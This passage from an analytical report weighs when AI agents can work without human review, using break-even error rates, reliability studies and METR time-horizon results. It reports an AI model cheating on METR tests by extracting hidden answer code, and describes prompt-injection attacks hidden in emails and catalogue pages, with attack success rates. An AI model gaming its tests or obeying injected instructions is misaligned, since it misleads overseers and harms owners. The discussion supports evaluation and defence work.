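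Under the strict thresholds, no publicly documented deployment qualifies. OpenClaw comes closest because it is general enough and can access things whose loss would seriously harm its owner. To qualify, it would have to do whole jobs without asking for help and take high-stakes actions unsupervised across different kinds of work. A private deployment could meet the thresholds without outsiders knowing, but nothing Anthropic or OpenAI has said about its own agents suggests that one does.

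Dropping the authorisation requirement would make the lenient case much easier to prove, because the agents at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon would count. There would still be no clear strict case, since all three were doing software work. Requiring authorisation from an organisation rather than a private owner would instead exclude most personal assistants, leaving mainly Andon Labs' experiment and the companies that let agents change live software after automated tests.

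## When is it cheaper to let an agent act without human review?

Some owners turn off OpenClaw's approvals, and some companies let agents change live software after only automated tests. Both have decided that human review is not worth its cost. Whether they are right depends on how often the agent makes errors, how much an error costs, how much a review costs and how many errors it catches. This is harder to calculate for a general agent, because the frequency and cost of errors vary from task to task.

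### The break-even error rate

Suppose an agent makes an error on a task with probability p, and the error causes a loss L. A review costs r and catches a share d of the errors. Without review, errors cost pL per task on average. With review, the owner pays r every time and still loses (1 − d)pL on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. Review therefore costs r and saves dpL, so dropping it pays only if

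p < r / (dL).

Suppose a review costs $20 and catches 80 per cent of errors. If an error costs $50, skipping the review saves money as long as the agent is wrong on less than 50 per cent of tasks. If an error costs $50,000, skipping it saves money only if the agent is wrong on less than 0.05 per cent of tasks, or one in 2,000.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for the special case in which the person is always right (d = 1). *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a similar comparison to content moderation and calculates the cost of review as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly pay.

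The rule slightly overstates the value of review because it assumes that correcting an error costs nothing and that reviewers never reject good work. It also leaves out the option of giving the task to a person. An unreviewed agent can cost much less than the person it replaces, and review can still reduce the cost further. Suppose an employee costs $200 per task and makes one error in 1,000 tasks, while the agent makes three. If each error costs $50,000, the average cost per task is $250 for the employee, $150 for the unreviewed agent and $50 for the reviewed agent.

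### Speed, volume and weak reviewers

Waiting for a reviewer can cost more than the review itself. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) defines a delegate as an agent that acts without anyone reviewing its choice, and points out that an agent must be a delegate if consulting a person before each action is impossible or too slow. Driverless cars and trading programs are examples. When the delay is tolerable, the owner can add its cost to r, which raises the break-even rate.

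Skipping review is also more likely to be cheaper when the reviewer misses most errors. In Biro's experiment with simulated patient messages, doctors caught only about a third of the planted errors. The table shows how much these factors matter.

| Loss from one error | $20 review catches 80% | $20 review catches a third | Review catches 80%, but delay costs another $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50% | Review never pays | Review never pays |
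| $5,000 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| $50,000 | 0.05% | 0.12% | 0.25% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0025% | 0.006% | 0.0125% |

The break-even rate depends much more on the size of the loss than on how fast or careful the reviewer is. If the reviewer catches nothing, paying for the review never makes sense, but that doesn't make the agent any safer. The owner may do better to improve the review or not give the agent the task.

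Improving review is difficult, partly because reviewers often do not know how poorly they are doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced silent defects, and they were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In the rule's terms, the interface lowered r and left d about the same. That makes review more worthwhile, unless the extra confidence leads people to check less.

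Agents can also produce more work than people can review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that review capacity does not grow just because agents can write more patches. *Beyond Code Generation* summarises a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated that autonomous agents increased commits (saved changes to code) by 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. Review, testing and integration are likely reasons for the gap. At Google, the author of an average code change spends about 60 minutes of active work getting it through review, so a $20 review would be cheap for professional software.

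When no reviewer is available, a company must choose between unreviewed work and no work. If the finished task is worth $100 and an error costs $50,000, unreviewed work is worthwhile on average at any error rate below 0.2 per cent. If a $20 review were available, the company would stop paying for it only when the error rate fell to a quarter of that. A shortage of reviewers can therefore lead a company to allow more unreviewed work even though its agents have not become more reliable.

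But volume also raises the loss if an error repeats unnoticed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's catalogue page containing hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent places 40 orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. L should then be the cost of all 40 bad orders, even though each one was within the agent's spending limit.

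### Why generality raises the bar

An average loss is a poor guide to whether a general agent needs review. Suppose an office agent does 1,000 tasks a month, and an error would cost $50 in 990 of them and $50,000 in the other 10. The average loss per error is about $550, which gives a break-even error rate of about 4.5 per cent. By that measure, an agent with a 1 per cent error rate needs no review, but that rate is 20 times too high for the 10 large tasks, which account for 91 per cent of the possible loss.

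The owner also has to know the error rate on the large tasks, which takes a lot of testing. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, as it did for Utah's acne patients. The agent therefore needs about 6,000 trials without an error to show that its error rate is below 0.05 per cent.

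*CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, uses the exact version of this formula. To show a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence, a program needs 45 trials if it never fails, 77 if it fails once and 132 if it fails three times. In the example with a $50,000 loss, one error would raise the number of trials needed from 6,000 to about 9,500. Small tests often cannot confirm that an agent meets even a modest target. In a worked example in *AgentAssay* (2026), 50 trials are too few to confirm that an agent succeeds at least 85 per cent of the time.

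Somebody must also check each trial for errors, and reviewers who catch 80 per cent of errors would need about 7,500 apparently clean trials instead of 6,000. A payments company that handles 1,000 similar cases a day could collect that many in about a week, at little extra cost if its staff already reviewed the cases. A company that negotiates 10 supply contracts a week would need more than 14 years, and would have replaced the model many times by then. According to *Beyond Code Generation*, it is an open research question whether evidence of reliability still holds after changes to the model and the software around it.

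Results from one type of task may not apply to another. Suppose an agent completes 6,000 trials without an error, but 5,940 of them are routine emails and 60 are payments. These results support an error rate below 0.05 per cent for that mixture of tasks, but only below about 5 per cent for payments alone. That limit is 100 times too high if one wrong payment costs $50,000. An agent with 20 unrelated types of high-stakes task would need about 120,000 error-free trials, assuming somebody can list the types. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every possible failure of an agent built to be flexible, and that thorough testing costs more than most organisations can afford.

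Tests can also be easier than real use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations in which an agent attempts a dangerous task several times and always fails. Those failures are evidence about real use only if the agent is no more likely to succeed there than in the test, and the test itself cannot confirm this. Tests of useful work have the same problem, since testing an agent on six thousand tidy invoices gives little evidence of how it will handle a forged one.

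These calculations are cautious in some respects. An owner who only wants the lowest average cost does not need 95 per cent confidence. If the owner initially considers every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, the expected rate after n trials without an error is 1/(n + 2), which falls below 0.05 per cent after about 2,000 trials. Evidence from one task can also apply to related tasks, since an agent that reads invoices accurately will probably read receipts well too. But an owner who relies on this has to guess which tasks are similar enough, and may discover a wrong guess only after a loss.

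Limiting losses is usually much easier than proving that errors are rare. If the owner caps each payment at $500 and detects repeated errors quickly, the break-even error rate rises to 5 per cent, and only about 60 trials without an error are needed to show that the agent's rate is below that. Companies therefore have a good reason to restrict what general-purpose agents can do, even when the models are capable of more.

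### Letting the agent decide when to ask

Owners can also use partial autonomy, where an agent handles most cases alone and escalates the rest to a person. The table gives the monthly cost of four policies for the office agent, assuming 1,000 tasks, a 1 per cent error rate and the same $20 review.

| Tasks reviewed | Cost of reviews | Average loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5,495 | $5,495 |
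| All 1,000 | $20,000 | $1,099 | $21,099 |
| The 10 large ones | $200 | $1,495 | $1,695 |
| Only 6 of the 10 large ones | $120 | $3,095 | $3,215 |

Reviewing only the large tasks is by far the cheapest policy, but missing four of them nearly doubles its total cost. If the stakes depend on the size of a payment, a fixed rule in the payment software can flag the large ones for review. It is much harder to write a rule that recognises the one email in a thousand that commits the company to a contract.

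The agent could instead ask for human review when it is unsure. Under DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule, it should act alone only if its probability of being wrong is no more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent needs to be at least 75 per cent sure it is right. If a review costs $20 and an error costs $50,000, it needs to be at least 99.96 per cent sure.

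DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel bookings. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction method was in that case and asked it to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once the stated accuracy passed about 53 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick did so only above about 92 per cent. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figures, most of the models overestimated their own accuracy. GPT-5-mini's estimates were close to correct on average, but only because they were far too low on some tasks and far too high on others.

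After the researchers trained one small model to calculate the expected cost before deciding, it made almost every escalation decision correctly, including on a type of task it had not trained on. But when it wasn't given the accuracy, it made up its own estimates and got about 84 per cent of the decisions right. These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may judge their own accuracy better. Even so, the difference between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent confidence matters when an error costs $50,000, and it takes thousands of cases to check whether an agent can tell them apart.

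An agent can also be confident about the wrong goal. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructions to an agent with contracts, which can never cover every situation. They consider it an open question when an agent should fill the gaps itself and when it should defer to a person. An agent told to cut travel costs may be correctly certain that cancelling a trip saves money, but not know that the trip was meant to keep an important customer.

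*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can pass its task to a senior one. Once the junior has finished its work, it should escalate if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance of being right, γ is the cost of escalating and L is the loss from a wrong decision. If the senior is right 95 per cent of the time and escalation costs $20, the threshold is 55 per cent for a $50 loss and almost 95 per cent for a $50,000 loss. However large the loss, the junior should not escalate if the senior is less likely to be right.

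*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models partial autonomy differently, as a choice of what share of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed. Harm per action rises with that share, because unreviewed errors feed into other unreviewed actions. In its example, the cheapest policy leaves 78 per cent of actions unreviewed if the initial expected harm per action is 30 per cent of the cost of a review, but only 8 per cent if it is 80 per cent of that cost. According to the book, nobody has estimated these parameters for a real deployment, so the example shows only that a moderate increase in harm can make it cheaper to review most actions.

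*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) starts from an error rate the organisation will accept, and uses experts' evaluations of past answers to decide which new answers to release and which to escalate. It also proves a lower limit on the number of evaluations needed. Partial autonomy saves reviewers' time only after people have checked enough answers to show where the agent can work alone.

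### Who pays for checking

A single review can cover many steps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) give the example of a data scientist who asks an AI system to find data, analyse it and draft a report, and then checks only the report. In their model, AI steps can run without review only inside such a chain. Adding a step to the chain makes it less likely to succeed but does not require another review, so it may be worthwhile to give AI a step that a person would do better. In data on actual work, steps done by AI tend to be next to each other, as the model predicts.

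Reviewing a chain of steps only at the end makes less sense when errors are expensive. Suppose a chain has 10 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, and each review costs $20. A single review at the end catches only 40 per cent of errors because earlier mistakes are hard to see, while reviewing every step catches 80 per cent. If an error costs $500, the reviews and missed errors together cost about $49 on average with a single review and $210 with 10 reviews. If an error costs $50,000, the averages are about $2,900 and $1,200. A review at the end may also be too late if a middle step sends a payment.

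The person who does the checking may also bear little of the loss from a missed error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who decides whether to use AI and how carefully to check its work. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. If 10 minutes of checking finds half the errors, the next 10 might find half of what remains. The employee weighs this effort against personal consequences, which may be much smaller than the employer's. In the model, a small difference in checking ability can change the employee's best choice from careful checking to none. The result is theoretical, but it shows that employees might skip checks for rational reasons, not only because they are tired or too trusting.

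Companies can have a similar incentive if other people suffer part of the damage. When an error causes $50,000 of harm but the company pays only $5,000, its break-even error rate rises from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. The company's share depends largely on liability law and insurance. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict that firms will therefore deploy agents in more and more tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. In their model, verification costs more when errors take longer to appear, which may be milliseconds for a faulty line of code and years for a bad investment. It costs less when reviewers have more experience, but Catalini, Hui and Wu expect that experience to become scarcer as AI takes over the work from which junior staff learn.

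The incentive to skip human review is real, but the prediction that the gap will keep widening depends on checking remaining limited by human time and experience. In the Bun rewrite, tests and a compiler did much of the checking, and other fields may develop similar automated checks. Catalini and colleagues are more pessimistic about using AI to check AI, because two models may miss the same errors.

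These blind spots can greatly affect the break-even error rate for dropping human review. Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands in tests. If a similar check caught 89 per cent of an agent's errors before human review, the break-even rate would rise from 0.05 to about 0.45 per cent when an error causes a $50,000 loss. If the check caught only 30 per cent, because it tended to make the same mistakes as the agent, the rate would be about 0.07 per cent. An owner who assumed the check caught 89 per cent of errors when it caught only 30 per cent would drop human review far too early.

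### Must designers "pick two"?

If no agent can be autonomous, reliable and open-ended (or "creative") at once, designers must choose two of the three. Besides the accumulation of errors, the argument is that an agent that is reliable without supervision would need rules for every situation, which would leave no room for creativity. A reliable and creative agent would need someone or something to catch its errors, so it would not be autonomous. An autonomous and creative agent would have neither complete rules nor a checker, and would eventually fail.

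That last step does not depend on creativity, so it applies equally to agents that are not creative. Waymo's cars do one job under tight restrictions, and they still crash occasionally. Supervision does not avoid the problem either. If an agent makes an error on 0.1 per cent of tasks and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of those errors, the chance of at least one uncaught error in 1,000 tasks falls from 63 to 18 per cent. Over 10,000 tasks, the chance is 86 per cent even with the reviewer. If reliability means that the chance of ever failing stays well below certainty, supervised creative agents are not reliable, which rules out the argument's second option.

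The assumption of a fixed error rate also matters. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a year, starts with an error rate of 0.1 per cent and halves it every year. Over an unlimited lifetime, it would make two errors on average and have about a 14 per cent chance of making none. Real agents are unlikely to improve forever, but their error rates could still fall below the break-even rate for a particular task.

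The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, for example because the agent has misunderstood a tax rule, long periods without errors become more likely, but the loss when errors do occur can be much larger. An owner who looks only at the chance of at least one error would see this as an improvement.

The argument is stronger when one error could bankrupt the company. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing bankruptcy. The chance of bankruptcy within a year is about 31 per cent. The break-even rule could still favour dropping review, because it averages losses over many tasks and assumes the company survives to benefit from the savings. Such a company should put a firm limit on what the agent can lose, or require approval for the few actions that could bankrupt it, even if this costs more on average.

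## How reliable are today's agents when nobody checks them?

To stop reviewing an agent's work, an owner needs its error rate to be below the break-even rate, which was 0.05 per cent in the example with a $50,000 loss. In published tests, general-purpose agents often fail at hundreds of times that rate. Many of those tests use harder tasks than paying an invoice, so their failure rates do not apply directly to such work, but the tests show what kinds of failure to expect and how hard they are to predict.

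### How errors compound

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has just under a 50 per cent chance of getting 70 steps right in a row (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.495). To get all 70 right 99 per cent of the time, it could make only about one error in 7,000 steps. This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, that every step has the same chance of error and that a single error ruins the task.

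The last assumption is often wrong, because an agent can notice and fix a mistake. If the error rate per step is e and the agent repairs a share c of its errors before they do damage, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. The table shows this chance for an error rate of 1 per cent.

| Share of errors the agent repairs | Success over 70 steps | Success over 700 steps |
|---|---|---|
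| None | 49% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 93% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 93% |

Cotra's answer to the argument that errors compound is that agents can correct their own mistakes. Self-correction only postpones the fall in success rate as tasks get longer, however. An agent that repairs 90 per cent of its errors does about as well over 700 steps as one that repairs none does over 70. A reliable test of the finished work helps much more, because the agent can start again whenever the test fails. If half of its attempts succeed, five attempts give it a 97 per cent chance of at least one success, however many steps each attempt takes.

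An agent can correct an error only if it can detect the error and the error can still be undone. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests run in a simulated computer shop in late 2025. A customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and told the customer that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible error and searched by product name instead. The search had worked as designed, so the other models received no error message.

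Software usually produces error messages, and version control makes mistakes easy to undo. A payment to the wrong supplier may produce no warning, and the money may be gone before anyone complains. The argument that errors compound is therefore weakest in programming and strongest in the high-stakes work where people most want reliable agents.

In OpenAI's own research work, coding agents complete long tasks more often than a constant error rate would predict. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, without human help, the company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If errors came at a constant rate and agents never repaired them, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46 per cent would drop to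 about 21 per cent. The agents may repair many of their errors, most of their failures may have little to do with task length, or OpenAI's researchers may give them only the easier long tasks.

METR's results support the view that many failures have little to do with task length. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task, so if each run were a coin toss, 97 per cent of the tasks would have mixed results. On many tasks the agent apparently lacked some skill or piece of knowledge, which more attempts would not supply.

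### What time horizons show

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that agents can do longer and longer tasks. An agent's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt more than 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time the professionals needed, and reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 per cent.

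Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is nearly five hours at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours at 50 per cent, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). That was half of what Cotra had expected from the best model at the end of the year, and it came within two months of her forecast. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact number literally.

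By June 2026, the 50 per cent horizon had become hard to measure reliably. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

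Long tasks are the main source of uncertainty. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, so the other times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to include the uncertainty in human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

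A tenfold increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete does not always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

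None of these horizons shows that an agent is ready for unsupervised high-stakes work. Even at the 80 per cent horizon, one attempt in five fails. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon because that would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extrapolation doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the assumptions used. If the curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons continued to 99 per cent, the horizon would be about seven seconds. If errors instead came at a constant rate on tasks shorter than 27 minutes, it would be a little over a minute.

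A time horizon also doesn't measure how much damage an agent does when it fails. Giving up and deleting a database both count as failing the task. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs require dealing with other people and have less definite goals. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

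### Success on real work

METR's newest study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes more of this messy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* report on the study. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are unlike most office work, but like many high-stakes decisions, they have answers that no program can check.

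The gap between agents' performance on tests and in real work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates each model's METR horizon at 80 per cent success from its general benchmark scores, then compares it with what OpenAI and Google report about research work inside their companies. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. These figures imply that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

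Those ratios are rough. Naam's benchmark-based horizons are extrapolations, some of them well beyond the 16 hours that METR trusts. Some of the companies' real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection he discusses. But even if he overestimated the gap tenfold, an agent would still complete real research tasks only about a quarter as long as its test results suggest.

Real-world performance is improving quickly, however. The 46 per cent success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks was twice the rate in March, and the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The type of work mattered more than its length. EconoTimes reports that agents succeeded on an estimated 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. An owner who knew only the average would misjudge how far to trust the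 agent with either job.

Agents succeed less often on their own than total success rates indicate, because people often step in. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had required at least one human intervention. Many of those tasks would probably have failed if nobody had been watching.

The latest models also fall short on work outside the companies that make them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. That standard is demanding, and a person can still save time by correcting a draft that falls below it, but when nobody checks the work, the uncorrected draft is the finished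 product.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Average success rates leave out much of what an owner needs to know before leaving an agent unsupervised. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 metrics covering four dimensions of reliability drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It applies them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

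Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to customers, issues refunds and changes bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, with randomness set to zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then tried five rephrasings of each instruction, gave the agent's tools a 20 per cent chance of failing, and changed the names and formats of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used another language model to judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

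| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs | Outcomes varied in all models. Agents chose similar actions each time but in a different order |
| Robustness (3 metrics) | Accuracy after tool faults, format changes and rephrased instructions | Most models handled faults and format changes well, but rephrasing reduced the accuracy of many |
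| Predictability (3 metrics) | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | Newer models stated more accurate confidence levels. On GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse |
| Safety (2 metrics) | How often agents break rules, and how severe the violations are | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

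Outcome consistency has a simple formula. If an agent succeeds in a share pₜ of its runs on task t, and there are T tasks, its score is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)².

A task contributes 1 to the consistency score if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each attempt five tasks five times. The first always succeeds on three tasks and always fails on two. The second succeeds in three of its five runs on every task. Both have an average success rate of 60 per cent, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.04.

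The first agent is much easier to use without supervision, because its owner can find the two tasks it cannot do and assign them to someone else. The second agent might fail at any task, and a successful trial run is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

With only five runs per task, the scores are imprecise and slightly too high. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0. Readers also found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier preprint of the study. The range of 30 to 75 per cent for outcome consistency in *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, may therefore be out of date, but the final version of the study still describes consistency as low across all models.

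Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the rest. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's airline tasks are more structured. If so, that is bad news for general agents, whose work is closer to GAIA.

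Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Models trained to reason before answering were generally more reliable, but their reliability still improved less than their accuracy.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available. The tests are also too small to confirm very high reliability. On one benchmark, five runs on 26 tasks make 130 attempts, so an agent that passed them all could still have an error rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. On the other, GAIA, there are 825 attempts and the limit would be about 0.4 per cent. The true limits are higher, because five runs on the same task give less information than runs on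 five different tasks.

### Are three to five nines necessary?

Rabanser and colleagues think an agent working autonomously in high-stakes settings would need to succeed 99.9 to 99.999 per cent of the time before its remaining unpredictability stopped mattering. They do not think agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

At 1,000 tasks a month, an agent with three nines makes one error a month on average, and an agent with five nines makes one in about eight years. The range fits the break-even rule reasonably well, since that rule required between three and four nines for a $50,000 loss (an error rate below 0.05 per cent) and between four and five nines for a $1 million loss. But the range is a judgement about high-stakes work in general, not a measurement, and the right number of nines depends on the task.

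Some high-stakes systems are acceptable with a much lower success rate. The FDA authorised the diabetic eye test to work alone although it missed about 13 per cent of the cases it was meant to catch. Its errors were easy to count and seldom urgent. This supports the researchers' argument that the nature of failures matters as much as their number. A general agent has no comparable list of errors, so it would need a much higher success rate to be equally acceptable.

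Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why they might be wrong. One is that other people might choose different metrics. To limit their own bias, they settled the list before running any experiments. Another is that accuracy might become so high that nobody needs to measure reliability separately. Very high accuracy guarantees high consistency, because an agent with average accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90 per cent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 per cent. In the final paper, the researchers accept this point for agents close to perfection but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks.

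The third reason is that reliability may still be improving fast, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. The researchers expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so moving from 99 to 99.9 per cent would take about as much work as moving from 90 to 99. They therefore reject a straight-line projection, which would have the reliability score reach 100 per cent in three years. If each tenfold reduction took two years, an agent now at 90 per cent would reach 99.9 per cent in four years and 99.999 per cent in eight.

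METR's trend gives a rough estimate of how long each extra nine of reliability might take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If errors come at a constant rate, each doubling halves the failure rate on a task of fixed length, so one more nine would take 13 to 23 months. The curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons implies slower progress, at 23 to 40 months per nine.

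An agent that succeeds at 99 per cent of tasks of some kind today would therefore need between three and ten years to reach 99.999 per cent. This estimate depends on a trend that nobody has measured at such high success rates. Progress could be much faster on tasks with good automatic checks, or much slower if the remaining errors come from unusual situations that the agent has never encountered.

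### Prompt injection

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents against accidents, such as a failed tool or an oddly worded customer request, and deliberately left out attacks. Attackers look for inputs that make an agent fail, so a low average error rate offers little protection against them.

In a prompt injection attack, text that an agent reads while working contains instructions that redirect it. An email might include a request, in white letters on a white background, to forward the owner's bank statements. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the email as one stream of text. It has learned to give more weight to the owner's instructions, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will. Traditional software can keep commands and data in separate channels, but language models cannot yet do this reliably.

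These attacks are much more dangerous when the attacker can try repeatedly. In November 2025, the security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 against a set of strong prompt injections. A single attempt succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. With 10 attempts, at least one succeeded in about a third of cases, and with 100 attempts, at least one succeeded in 63 per cent. Competing models did worse. Newer models probably resist more of these attacks, but sending 100 emails costs an attacker almost nothing.

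The pattern also suggests that the model resisted attacks well in some situations and poorly in others. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would almost always succeed, but in more than a third of cases all 100 failed. Consistency is a drawback here, because an attack that works on an agent once will probably work again, including on everyone else who uses the same model.

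In the same month, Anthropic reported that extra safeguards had reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to about 1 per cent, which it still considered a meaningful risk. Published attack success rates may be too low if the testers did not adapt their attacks to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although their developers had originally reported rates near zero.

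Broad access makes prompt injection worse in two ways. An agent that reads more sources gives attackers more places to put their text, and an agent with more tools gives them more to gain. For example, a thief who wants money gains nothing from hijacking a mailing-list agent that can't make payments. An agent that can read 10 kinds of source and use 10 tools has 100 possible attack routes, because any source might trigger any tool. Dividing the work among 10 agents that each have one source and one tool leaves only 10 routes, as long as the agents don't pass text to each other.

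The most dangerous agents can read text from strangers, access private data and send messages to the outside world. A general office assistant usually needs all three abilities. Its owner could remove one, or let it use outside text only in a separate process without tools, but each restriction prevents some legitimate work. For example, an agent that must decide on its actions before it opens an email cannot follow a customer's emailed request to change a delivery address. Generality therefore conflicts more directly with security than with ordinary accuracy.

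### Cheating and concealment

Agents sometimes fail even when nobody is attacking them, in ways that ordinary testing can miss. One way is cheating, where an agent passes the test of its work without doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, looked up the expected answer in METR's tasks. Cheating weakens the best remedy for compounding errors, because an agent that manipulates a test can pass it with a wrong answer.

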